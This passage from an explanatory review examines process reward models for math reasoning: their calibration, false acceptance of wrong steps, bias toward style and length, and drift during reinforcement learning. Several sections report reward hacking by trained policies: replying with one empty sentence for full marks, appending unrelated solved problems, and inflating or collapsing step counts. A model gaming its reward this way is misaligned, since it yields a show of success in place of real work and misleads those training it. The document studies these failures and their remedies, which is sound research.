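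The results with the wrong question are also evidence against the explanation that these PRMs ignore the question. A PRM that ignored it would choose equally well whichever question it was given, but the Llama PRM's choices with the wrong question were worse than no selection at all. A simpler explanation is that a full solution usually repeats the numbers and conditions it needs from the question, so removing the question takes away little information, while a wrong question contradicts the solution.

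Shortening the solution is also hard to interpret as a test of causal understanding. The second half of a proof may rely on results from the first, so a PRM that measured correctness perfectly should lower its score when the first half is missing. An unfinished solution may also have a different value from a finished one. *CRoS* (2026) warns of a similar problem with training rewards that measure how removing reasoning steps affects the answer. These rewards mix the causal contribution of the reasoning with the loss of the information it contained.

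The title's contrast between consistency and causality is about how a question relates to its solution. A PRM could pass all of these tests and still fail to distinguish a decisive step from one that contributes nothing, since both can be consistent with the surrounding text. Rewording steps without changing their meaning would test more directly whether a score depends on style, but measuring a step's contribution requires comparison with rollouts or interventions.

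### What follows for process reward models

Du and colleagues' results are the most relevant to PRMs because their critics are close to PRMs in design. Du and colleagues use self-advantage, which is based on whether the policy will repeat its own answer, while a PRM for training should predict success. The two are the same in solutions with right answers, so the weak results in the right-hand column of their table apply directly to advantage as a training reward. The stronger results on wrong answers may not carry over, because a step can commit the policy to a particular wrong answer without changing a chance of success that was already close to zero.

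A more serious limitation is that all of the solutions came from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were similar to those for the smallest, but that pattern may not hold for far larger models. On problems of a given difficulty, stronger models also produce more solutions in which success is more likely than not from the first step onwards. The share of these solutions rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest, and from 24% to 61% when the smallest model used its thinking mode. Most steps in such solutions can add little, so a PRM for a strong policy would need training data from problems that the policy sometimes fails.

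The test also differs from guided search because Du and colleagues ranked steps from many different points, while a search scores alternative next steps at the same point. Comparing those alternatives could be easier, since they share the same problem and earlier steps. But Kazemnejad and colleagues' value network did poorly at this kind of comparison, which isn't encouraging.

In reinforcement learning, a weak score can still be useful. In solutions with correct answers, the critics' top-ranked steps were roughly four to nine times as likely to be consequential as an average step. If the remaining errors are random, they partly cancel over many solutions, as the noise in rollout estimates does. *Rewarding Progress* supports this, since the advantages that improved training there also came from a network that read only text. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because if a critic favours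 steps that merely sound like a breakthrough, the policy can learn to write more of them. Neither Du and colleagues nor He and colleagues trained a policy on their scores, so their results don't show which kind of error would dominate.

Other definitions of contribution may also be easier to predict. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell high-credit from low-credit steps by reading them in context. The labels came from an experiment in which they made the policy unlearn each step.

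The critics' scores would be of little use for explaining a single solution, where errors cannot average out. In solutions with right answers, 84% to 92% of the steps that the critics rank in the top 0.5% are not consequential.

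## Wrong but plausible steps that score too high

When a PRM gives a wrong step a high score, it rewards a mistake, which is worse than failing to reward a decisive step. Poor calibration and poor ranking are separate faults that can each produce such scores. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the steps that receive 0.8 turn out well. Ranking is poor when a wrong step scores higher than a right one.

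Suppose the true chances of success after two candidate steps are 0.50 and 0.20. A PRM that scores them 0.95 and 0.90 is badly calibrated but still ranks the better step higher. If a PRM instead gives every step the dataset's average success rate, it is perfectly calibrated over that dataset, but its scores can't be used to choose between steps.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that best-of-N selection and beam search use only the order of the scores, so they don't need calibration. That is true if each candidate has a single score. But under the product rule, a distortion that preserves the order of individual steps can still reverse the order of whole solutions. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and another has two steps at 0.7. Their products are 0.45 and 0.49, so the second ranks higher. If an overconfident PRM gives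 0.99, 0.80 and 0.85 in place of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, the products become 0.79 and 0.72, and the first solution ranks higher.

### How far scores exceed success rates

Park and colleagues measured the calibration of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best small open PRMs. They sampled solutions from six language models, had each model continue repeatedly from every step, and compared the share of continuations that reached the right answer with the PRM's score for that step. They then recalibrated the PRM for each language model by retraining its last layer on rollouts from 500 other questions.

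The table shows the expected calibration error. It is calculated by sorting the scores into bins, finding the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of scores in each bin. The two R1 models are small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model that wrote the solutions | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, recalibrated | AIME 2024–25, original | AIME 2024–25, recalibrated |
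|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Overestimates account for 71 to 92% of the squared error on MATH-500 and more than 96% on AIME. Park and colleagues say that the problem is worse for weaker models. This is broadly true on MATH-500, but on AIME R1-Qwen-7B has the largest error, even though it is the strongest of the six models on those problems. One possible reason is that the weakest models make obvious mistakes, while a stronger model's failed attempts look more like successful ones.

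Some of this error comes from comparing the score with something it was not trained to predict. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained mainly on labels that mark where a solution goes wrong. Llama-3.2-1B answers only 0.4% of the AIME questions correctly, so a PRM that judged every step perfectly would look badly miscalibrated here, because it would score a sound opening step near 1 when the estimated chance of success is near 0.

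A similar gap arises even when the labels come from rollouts. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score r into two parts:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Here q₁ is the success rate of the policy that produced the training rollouts, and q₂ is the success rate of the policy that now uses the PRM. More training on the first policy's rollouts can shrink r − q₁ but not q₁ − q₂. In their experiments with questions about images, the PRM's errors centred on zero for new questions from familiar datasets and were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. The scores were systematically too high when a weaker model with 2 billion parameters answered the questions.

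The proposed remedy combines several scoring heads, giving more weight to heads that fit held-out labels and to heads that give lower scores. It reduced the average calibration error on four benchmarks from 0.257 to 0.186 and raised best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. Two other PRMs in the comparison had a higher calibration error (0.286) than the standard PRM but selected slightly better answers (about 55.6% accuracy). The differences are small, but they are consistent with the distinction between calibration and ranking.

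Recalibration works less well than the table suggests. Success rates on AIME are so low that a model can get a small average error by predicting low values nearly everywhere. When Park and colleagues gave each bin equal weight, the recalibrated error for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME was still 0.40, down from 0.46. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, also found that PRMs overestimate success. Their correction, which learns a distribution of possible success rates for each step, works well for PRMs whose ranking is already reliable.

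Calibration matters most when a system uses the score as a probability. Park and colleagues use it to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

A 99% chance of at least one correct answer (C = 0.99) requires 7 independent attempts if each succeeds with probability p = 0.5, and 44 if p = 0.1. With the original scores, the system drew about one sample per question of a possible 64, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8% of MATH-500, compared with 47.6% when it used all 64. With recalibrated scores, the system drew 64% of the possible samples and the model solved 46.2%.

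Miscalibrated rewards can also bias reinforcement learning, as *SWE-RM* (2025) argues for reward models that grade whole attempts at software tasks. But calibration alone isn't enough for training, because a constant score can be calibrated but gives the policy no learning signal.

### Why wrong steps pass

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examines ranking errors. It argues that PRMs give too much credit to plausible wrong steps because their training data contains so many correct ones. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are labelled correct, but only 14.2% of full solutions are. One error makes a whole solution wrong, and labelling stops at that error, so a solution that fails at its eighth step supplies seven correct steps and one incorrect step.

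When a PRM trained with cross-entropy can't tell a group of steps apart, it gives each one the group's average label. If 73% of the steps are right, each gets 0.73, and a cut-off of 0.5 accepts them all, including the wrong ones. These scores would be well calibrated on data with the same mix, so an imbalance between right and wrong steps can produce false positives without miscalibration. For the same reason, the imbalance needn't damage the ranking. If it were the whole problem, raising the cut-off would fix much of it.

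On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 95.4% of the correct steps but rejects only 30.7% of the wrong ones. Even so, 89% of the steps it accepts are correct, because most steps in the benchmark are. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs consistently accept too much, but in their own table GenPRM-7B errs the other way. It writes out its reasoning before judging a step, and it accepts only 52.3% of correct steps and rejects 73.9% of wrong ones. The two rates average 63% for both PRMs, so the PRMs seem to differ mainly in how readily they accept a step, not in how well they tell correct steps from wrong ones.

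The imbalance in PRM800K also can't directly explain the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose training labels came mainly from consensus filtering. Its data may well have a similar imbalance, but Agrawal and colleagues don't report one.

The false-positive rate also depends on the benchmark. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that the same PRM locates the first error exactly in 55 to 72% of flawed ProcessBench solutions, depending on the subset. This is much better than its 30.7% on PRMBench, even though locating the first error is a stricter task than rejecting a wrong step. Part of the gap may come from PRMBench counting needless steps as wrong even when they are true.

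### A ceiling on best-of-N selection

Agrawal and colleagues prove that false positives can limit best-of-N selection however many solutions one samples. Imagine a judge that either accepts or rejects a whole solution. A share p of the policy's solutions are correct. The judge accepts all of these and a share a of the wrong ones, so it accepts a random solution with probability p + (1 − p)a. All accepted solutions have the same score, so the selection picks one of them at random. As N grows, at least one acceptance becomes almost certain, and the chance that the chosen solution is correct approaches

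p / (p + (1 − p)a).

With p = 0.3, a random choice is right 30% of the time. The ceiling is about 38% at a = 0.693 and 48% at a = 0.471, the rate after the retraining described below. More samples make up for false rejections but not for false acceptances. If the judge accepts no wrong solutions but rejects half of the correct ones, sixteen samples include at least one accepted solution 93% of the time, and any accepted solution is right.

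These numbers are only illustrative, because the theorem is about whole solutions and the measured rates are for individual steps. Real PRM scores are also graded, and the top-scoring solution may be more reliable than a typical accepted one.

The contrast between the two errors is sharp only when the judge makes one kind and not the other. If it also rejects a share b of the correct solutions, the ceiling becomes

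p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a),

and false rejections lower it too. The table applies this formula to the PRMBench rates that Agrawal and colleagues report, again with p = 0.3 and treating step rates as if they were rates for whole solutions.

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Illustrative ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 0.37 |
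| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B after retraining | 87.3% | 52.9% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 0.46 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 0.46 |

GenPRM has by far the lowest overall PRMBench score of the six, 50.5, but it ties for the highest ceiling. A judge that rejects half of the right answers can still find one to accept when samples are unlimited, but often not when it has only eight samples of a hard problem.

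### Training on comparisons

The retraining method, called PRISM, shows the PRM two possible next steps after the same partial solution, one right and one wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between their scores:

−log σ(r_right − r_wrong),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the right step scores 0.85 and a nearly identical wrong one 0.80, cross-entropy pushes the wrong score hard towards 0. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this also suppresses the valid reasoning that the two steps share. The comparison loss only widens the gap. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing in it ties a score to a probability. PRISM therefore addresses ranking at the possible expense of calibration.

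PRM800K provides about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers take a later step from the same solution and use it as the wrong choice at an earlier point. In their example, a solution to a quadratic equation states the final root before the simplifications that lead to it. This brings the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

Treating later steps as wrong can penalize steps that are true and even efficient shortcuts. In the example of adding multiples of 3, a policy that wrote "3 × 21 = 63" straight after the list of multiples would raise its chance of success from 0.45 to nearly 1. PRISM would treat that step as a negative because it comes too early. This trains the PRM to reject unsupported conclusions, but also to expect steps in the original solution's order.

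Training starts with pairs of steps that the PRM already scores far apart, then moves to pairs with closer scores. The researchers discard pairs in which the PRM prefers the wrong step because they consider them too hard to learn from reliably. But these pairs are the clearest examples of the fault the researchers set out to correct.

PRISM reduced the false-positive rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps rejected rose from under 5% to 12.7%. Ordinary pointwise training on augmented data reduced false positives only to 67.0%, so the comparisons seem to matter. On ProcessBench, the result looks more like increased strictness. After the third round of training, the PRM found errors in 72.6% of the flawed MATH solutions, up from 67.0%, but it passed only 82.0% of the sound ones, down from 91.1%. Its average F1 over the four subsets fell by just under a point.

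Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of up to 22% in guided search and 33% in best-of-N selection on mathematics and code. They used only 100 MATH problems, so the standard error can be as high as five percentage points. They also chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score instead of keeping the single best solution, so the ceiling formula doesn't apply to these experiments.

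PRISM gave mixed results as a reward in GRPO. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 42.5% on GSM8K and 15.8% on MATH-500 when trained with PRISM, compared with 31.2% and 14.2% when trained with the original PRM. The PRISM policy did slightly worse on two other test sets, and neither policy solved any AIME problems. On AMC, another competition, PRISM raised the score from 3.6% to 9.6%, which would correspond to 3 and 8 correct answers out of 83. The comparison includes neither the untrained policy nor one trained on final answers, so it shows which PRM was the better reward but not whether either was worth using.

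### Reasoning models

Many PRMs were trained on short, orderly solutions, while newer models write long ones with hesitation, backtracking and self-checks. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on four standard math models and three reasoning models. At each step, the model generated five continuations and the search kept the one the PRM scored highest. This raised the standard models' accuracy by up to a relative 70%. It did not improve the reasoning models, and accuracy fell by up to 14% for some of them.

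To find out why, the researchers trained linear probes, simple regressions that predict the PRM's score from the activity in one of its layers. For standard solutions, probes on the early layers predicted almost nothing, and prediction improved only in the later half of the network. For the reasoning models' text, a probe on the second layer already explained over 60% of the variation in scores. Since early layers mostly encode surface properties of text, this suggests that the scores depended on those properties. It could also mean that many steps in these texts are stock phrases, which are easy to recognise and reasonably get similar scores.

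They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, whose triggers people can inspect. In a middle layer, 50 of 32,768 features were consistently more active on the reasoning models' text. Forty of these responded to whitespace, special characters, punctuation and similar formatting, and only ten to mathematical content or the way mathematical solutions are written.

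Dontsov and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the PRM relies on style, but their data don't establish that. They selected the features because they distinguish two kinds of text, and those texts obviously differ in formatting. The 80% figure therefore describes how the texts differ, not what determines the score. Switching the features off and rescoring the steps would show whether the features affect the score. Another possible test is to change a solution's structure while keeping its final answer, as *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) does in its stress tests of PRMs.

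The same PRM can still help reasoning models. Park and colleagues used it to choose among 64 finished solutions, which raised R1-Llama-8B from 67.3% to 82.4% on MATH-500 and R1-Qwen-7B from 75.6% to 86.4%. Ordinary beam search helped less, reaching 70.2% and 82.8%. Part of the failure may therefore come from committing to one step at a time. A search that keeps only the tidiest continuation may discard an expression of doubt that would have led the model to find its mistake.

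*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar styles of step. Unfamiliar subject matter may be the smaller problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, found that PRMs trained on mathematics did about as well on code as PRMs trained for code. They also found that PRMs tend to give higher scores to responses with similar underlying patterns, which would put sound reasoning in an unusual style at a disadvantage.

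### Adjusting scores for misleading features

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) intervene on a PRM's internal features. In one of their examples, the PRM gives a score of 0.973 to a step that requires 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number satisfies. They attribute such scores to features unrelated to correctness, such as length, style and common phrases, which tended to accompany good labels in the training data.

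Their method has three stages. They first train sparse autoencoders on the PRM's activity over 18,000 solutions. They then label each step as either wrong but high-scoring or normal, and use t-tests to find the features whose average activity differs most between the two groups. Finally, they rescore each step with the suspect features set to a range of typical values and average the results:

adjusted score = Σ_z (score with the features set to z) × P(z),

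where P(z) is how often the value z occurs in the data. Suppose a step scores 0.97 with a misleading feature present and 0.60 with it absent, and the feature occurs in 20% of all steps. The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.60, or about 0.67, whether or not this particular step has the feature.

In beam search with two PRMs and three policies, the adjustment raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. It improved accuracy in all twelve comparisons and required no retraining of the PRM or the policy. It lowered the scores of the misleading steps by only about 0.04 on average, while changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. A reduction that small would leave the impossible inequality above 0.9, so the gains presumably come from cases where candidate steps have similar scores.

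The method picks features using a t-test between a group of steps that are all wrong and a group that are mostly right, so it will also find features that signal real errors. Comparing wrong steps that score high with wrong steps that score low would isolate the misleading features better.

"Causal" in the title refers to the causes of the score. Song and colleagues treat style as a confounder, a common cause of both the reasoning text and its label, and apply backdoor adjustment, the standard statistical correction for a measurable confounder. Style is arguably part of the text rather than a cause of it. The method more directly measures how far the PRM's output depends on certain internal features, which is a causal question about the PRM. It does not compare what the policy would achieve with and without a step. Even a perfect adjustment would leave a score that tracks whether a step is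 correct rather than how much it contributes.

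## Drift toward style, length and number of steps during training

A policy trained on a PRM's scores can learn to write whatever the PRM overrates. It may drift toward a particular style, longer or shorter solutions, or more or fewer steps, even if these changes don't improve its answers.

### Scores for reworded and corrupted solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) began with tests that involve no training. They had GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions in eight ways and measured how each edit changed a PRM's score for the whole solution. Four edits keep the meaning and should not change the score. The other four change or remove something the solution depends on. The table shows the average change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

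| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Adding words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Cutting words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering text within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
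| Inserting a false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Removing the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Changes in wording moved both PRMs' scores by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions. Their detection of corrupted solutions was much less consistent, and the paper contradicts itself about which PRM detects what. According to the main text, Skywork reliably penalises an unrelated question, with a peak near −0.8, while Qwen's score barely changes. The appendix averages, shown above, suggest the opposite. With an average of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of Skywork's scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more, so the table and the word "reliably" can't both be right. A figure caption in the appendix also describes Qwen as missing false assumptions, although its average drop for them is 0.78, about five times Skywork's. The main text describes two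 clusters for this edit, one near −1 and one near zero, which fits the table if Qwen caught nearly four in five of the false assumptions.

If the table is right, Qwen was better at detecting every corruption except a missing question, which isn't an error in the reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong for a PRM whose score falls by 0.85 when the numbers in the question stop matching the solution.

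Skywork's weak response to false assumptions may not be a fault either. It estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and the researchers used its score for the last step. For Qwen, which is meant to find the first error, they used the lowest step score. In their example, the inserted sentence assumes that a and b are both greater than 20, and the calculation then continues as before. The assumption makes a step incorrect, but it may hardly change the chance of reaching the right answer.

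### Length bias

By 2023, researchers had shown that reward models for whole answers tend to overrate long ones. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same bias in PRMs. They lengthened steps without changing the meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model write a wordier version. The PRMs consistently scored the longer versions higher.

This conflicts with Tiwari and colleagues' finding that added words slightly lowered the scores. One possible reason is that the scores in their test may have been too high to rise much. Changing the numbers in the question lowered Qwen's score by 0.85 on average, so the original solutions in that comparison must have averaged at least 0.85. If the solutions in the wordiness test had similar scores, extra words could have raised the average by at most 0.15. The PRMs may also differ. Zheng and colleagues plot the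 increase but give no average to compare with the table above.

Their correction has two parts. One subtracts a penalty proportional to the length of the step. The other is a second network, trained so that its output b correlates with length as strongly as possible, while the PRM's score r is trained to correlate with length as little as possible. With constants c and α, the corrected reward can be written as

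σ(b) · (r − c) − α · length,

where σ is the logistic function. The training loss favours a strong correlation between b and length in either direction. If b happens to rise with length, the first term gives long steps a higher reward whenever r is above c, so the correction works as intended only if training settles on the opposite sign. Removing all correlation with length could also discard useful information, since, as Zheng and colleagues note, extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning.

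They tested the correction by choosing among 16 solutions per problem from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Lengths are averages for the chosen solutions.

| PRM | MATH-500 accuracy | Length | GSM-Plus accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base PRM | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
| With the length penalty only | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| With the full correction | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 45.0% | 595 | 73.9% | 284 |
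| With the correction, PRM not retrained | 49.0% | 331 | 74.4% | 218 |

With the length penalty alone, the PRM chose shorter solutions, but accuracy hardly changed. (A second table gives 43.2% on MATH-500 for the same setting, but the average in that row is consistent with 44.8%.) The full correction did better on both length and accuracy, so some of what it removed was probably misleading. The strength of the original bias is unclear because Zheng and colleagues don't report the average length of all 16 candidates, and the base PRM may have chosen solutions of ordinary length.

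They also used the correction in a small reinforcement learning experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained on corrected scores was more accurate and wrote shorter solutions than one trained on the original scores.

### Training on the score alone

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME. They used GRPO with a PRM's score as the only reward and tracked accuracy separately. They ran the training once with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and once with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

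With Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked at 3 to 4%, or about one of its 30 problems. Skywork's score is supposed to estimate the chance of success, so by the end it was too high by more than 0.7. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

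That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a PRM that checks for errors can correctly give it full marks. A better error detector would not have prevented this collapse, which was caused by using such a score as the whole reward.

To find out what had raised the Skywork scores, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on. If the reasoning had earned the higher scores, they should have survived a change of wording. The average scores were:

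- 0.246 for the policy before training
- 0.641 for the trained policy
- 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rewording.

Training therefore raised the score by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395, and rewording removed 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169 of that. The share of the gain that depended on wording is

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%.

The figure could be too high or too low. Rewording may slightly lower the score of any text, and the researchers don't report a control in which they reworded the untrained policy's solutions. In the static test, rewording lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by 0.02 on average. Subtracting that amount from the drop would leave a share of about 38%.

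The remaining 57% of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning, because rewording preserves the number of steps, the order of the argument and any impressive-looking but wrong mathematics, all of which may have raised the score. Accuracy on the training problems barely moved, so most of the gain probably didn't come from better reasoning. The 43% is better read as the part that this test can attribute to style.

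### Why a PRM that ignores wording can still cause drift

Rewording changed Skywork's scores by 0.02 in the static test but by 0.17 on the trained policy's solutions. The tests used different sizes of the Skywork PRM, which may explain part of the difference. But there are also three reasons to expect training to produce a large difference.

The static figures are averages over edits that were not selected for their effect on the score, whereas training favours edits that raise it. Adding words changed Skywork's score by −0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the changes are normally distributed and vary as much among edits of one solution as across solutions, the best of 16 edits would raise the score by about 0.08. GRPO makes a similar comparison within every group of attempts, and the policy that generates the next group already leans towards the higher-scoring style.

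GRPO also magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose ten attempts at a hard problem all fail and get the same score, except that four contain a stock phrase that adds 0.01. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, those four get an advantage of +1.22, the same as four right answers out of ten would get under an outcome reward. If each update raised the odds of the phrase by 10%, a phrase that began in 1% of solutions would be in more than 99% of them after 100 updates. A sensitivity of 0.01 is negligible in a static test, but when nothing else separates the attempts, it can determine what the policy learns.

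Finally, repeated updates can take the policy's outputs far beyond the edits that anyone has tested. None of the eight edits reduces a solution to its opening remark, so the static results could not be used to predict how Qwen's PRM would score such a remark alone. They show only that scores are stable under edits of that kind and size to solutions that models had already written.

Tiwari and colleagues optimised short insertions to raise the scores of flawed solutions. This worked easily against the smallest of three PRMs but had little or no success against the other two. Ordinary reinforcement learning still produced a policy that got full marks from one of those two, Qwen's PRM. A policy also needs little searching to find high-scoring text when a PRM already accepts many plausible wrong steps, as Agrawal and colleagues found.

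### Rewards that depend on the number of steps

The policy usually controls where its steps begin and end, so it can change the number of steps without changing the reasoning. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *SPARK* that the policy learned to do this, adding steps under one reward formula and removing them under another.

Their PRM has 14 billion parameters and writes an explanation before judging each step and then the final answer. To label its training data, they had a larger model judge each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step, without using the known answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In the simplest version, the reward was the PRM's final verdict, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

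At first the policy exploited this verdict by appending other problems. In one example, it was asked how many minutes a walk takes. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then added an unrelated exercise in multiplying a matrix by a number and solved it correctly. The PRM gave the whole response a reward of 1. Rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. A reward model that judged only the final answer failed in the same way, though only after about 400 training steps, so scoring individual solution steps was not the cause.

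Step inflation appeared when Rahman and colleagues added the average step score to the reward. If the PRM accepts k of n steps and gives the verdict y, the reward is

0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y.

Suppose a failed solution has 19 steps, three of which the PRM rejects. Its reward is 0.4 × 16/19, or about 0.34. If the policy splits the sound steps into smaller ones until there are 39 steps, with the same three rejected, the reward rises to about 0.37. This small gain can affect training more than the weight of 0.4 suggests, because when every attempt in a group fails, the verdicts are all zero. The step average then provides the entire learning signal, and GRPO magnifies small differences in it by normalizing rewards within the group.

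In their published example, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Both solutions correctly give 70. If the PRM accepted every step of the shorter solution, that solution already earned the maximum reward, so the padding gained nothing on this problem. The policy may have learned the habit on problems where the PRM rejected some steps. The longer solution also makes a mistake that the shorter one doesn't, listing 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and discarding it two steps later. Under this formula, rejecting one step in 39 lowers the reward by about 0.01, half as much as rejecting one in 19.

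A third formula, called selective advantage, sets the verdict-based advantage to zero wherever it conflicts with the step label. Correct steps in failed solutions then go unpunished, and incorrect steps in successful solutions go unrewarded. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. Rahman and colleagues explain that the PRM had trouble with long solutions and marked few steps as wrong, so most steps kept their advantages. That holds for successful solutions, but in failed ones, every step the PRM wrongly accepts loses its negative advantage. A long failed solution could therefore escape most of its punishment, which is a more direct incentive to write long solutions.

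The opposite drift came from a formula that combines the verdict with step rewards of +1/K for a correct step and −1/K for an incorrect one, where K is the number of steps. The policy learned to put the whole solution into a single step. If all the steps are correct, their rewards add up to 1 for any K, but the algorithm favors a single step because it subtracts the average step reward, μ, once for every remaining step, counting the current one. Suppose μ is 0.05. Before scaling, a one-step solution gets 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. In a ten-step solution, the first step gets 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 and the last gets 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. Rahman and colleagues add that the PRM split the one long step into parts and usually marked the first part correct, which was enough to give the policy a positive advantage.

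Exact advantages would not create either incentive, because splitting or merging steps does not change their total credit. In the earlier example of adding multiples of 3, factoring the sum has an advantage of +0.45. Writing it as two steps might give +0.20 and +0.25, which still total +0.45. This fixed total only removes the incentive to change the number of steps. If a PRM estimates the values, a policy can still gain by writing in a style that raises the final estimate.

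### Format rules, penalties and accuracy

Rahman and colleagues stopped the appended problems with a format rule that rewarded a response only if it had exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result and nothing after the answer. This kind of fix is effective because a program can check it, and persuasive wording can't change the result. However, it blocks only the exploit they had already seen. For step inflation and single-step collapse, they mention step penalties but give no formula, so it is unclear how strong the penalties had to be.

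Length penalties can themselves cause drift. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) studied them in GRPO without a PRM. The reward gave correct answers a bonus for being short and wrong answers a penalty for being long, with a weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Every run with a penalty weight above zero eventually collapsed: the reasoning became very short, and accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 training steps. GRPO's normalisation would explain why even the smallest weight had this effect. If all the attempts in a group fail and their rewards differ only by a weight times their length, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers equally fast at any nonzero weight. The paper attributes the instability only to the penalty on wrong answers, but one run without that penalty also collapsed, so the bonus for short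 correct answers may also be risky.

With the format rule in place, the PRM was a good reward. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematical test sets.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter policy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5% |
| Check of the final answer | 43.9% |
| Verdict of a PRM that gives no explanations | 44.1% |
| Verdict of a PRM that explains each judgement | 47.4% |

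The lead over the answer check is surprising because the PRM's training used no known answers. The lead is a single problem on each of the two AIME tests, but it also holds in averages over 16 attempts per problem (26.7% against 22.7% in 2024, and 22.7% against 15.8% in 2025). A control with random rewards produced no improvement.

However, the 47.4% result isn't evidence for rewarding individual steps, because every token in a solution received the same advantage in that run, based on the PRM's final verdict. The PRM's step judgements affected training only through that verdict.

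Rahman and colleagues compared the four formulas on three of the test sets. The verdict alone reached 41.1%, the formula that divides by the number of steps 41.2%, and selective advantage 44.0%. Adding the average step score gave the worst result. So step judgements helped most when they could only cancel part of an advantage and could not add reward. Such a rule reduces what a policy can gain from extra steps but does not eliminate it, since length still grew without a penalty.

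### How far the results generalise

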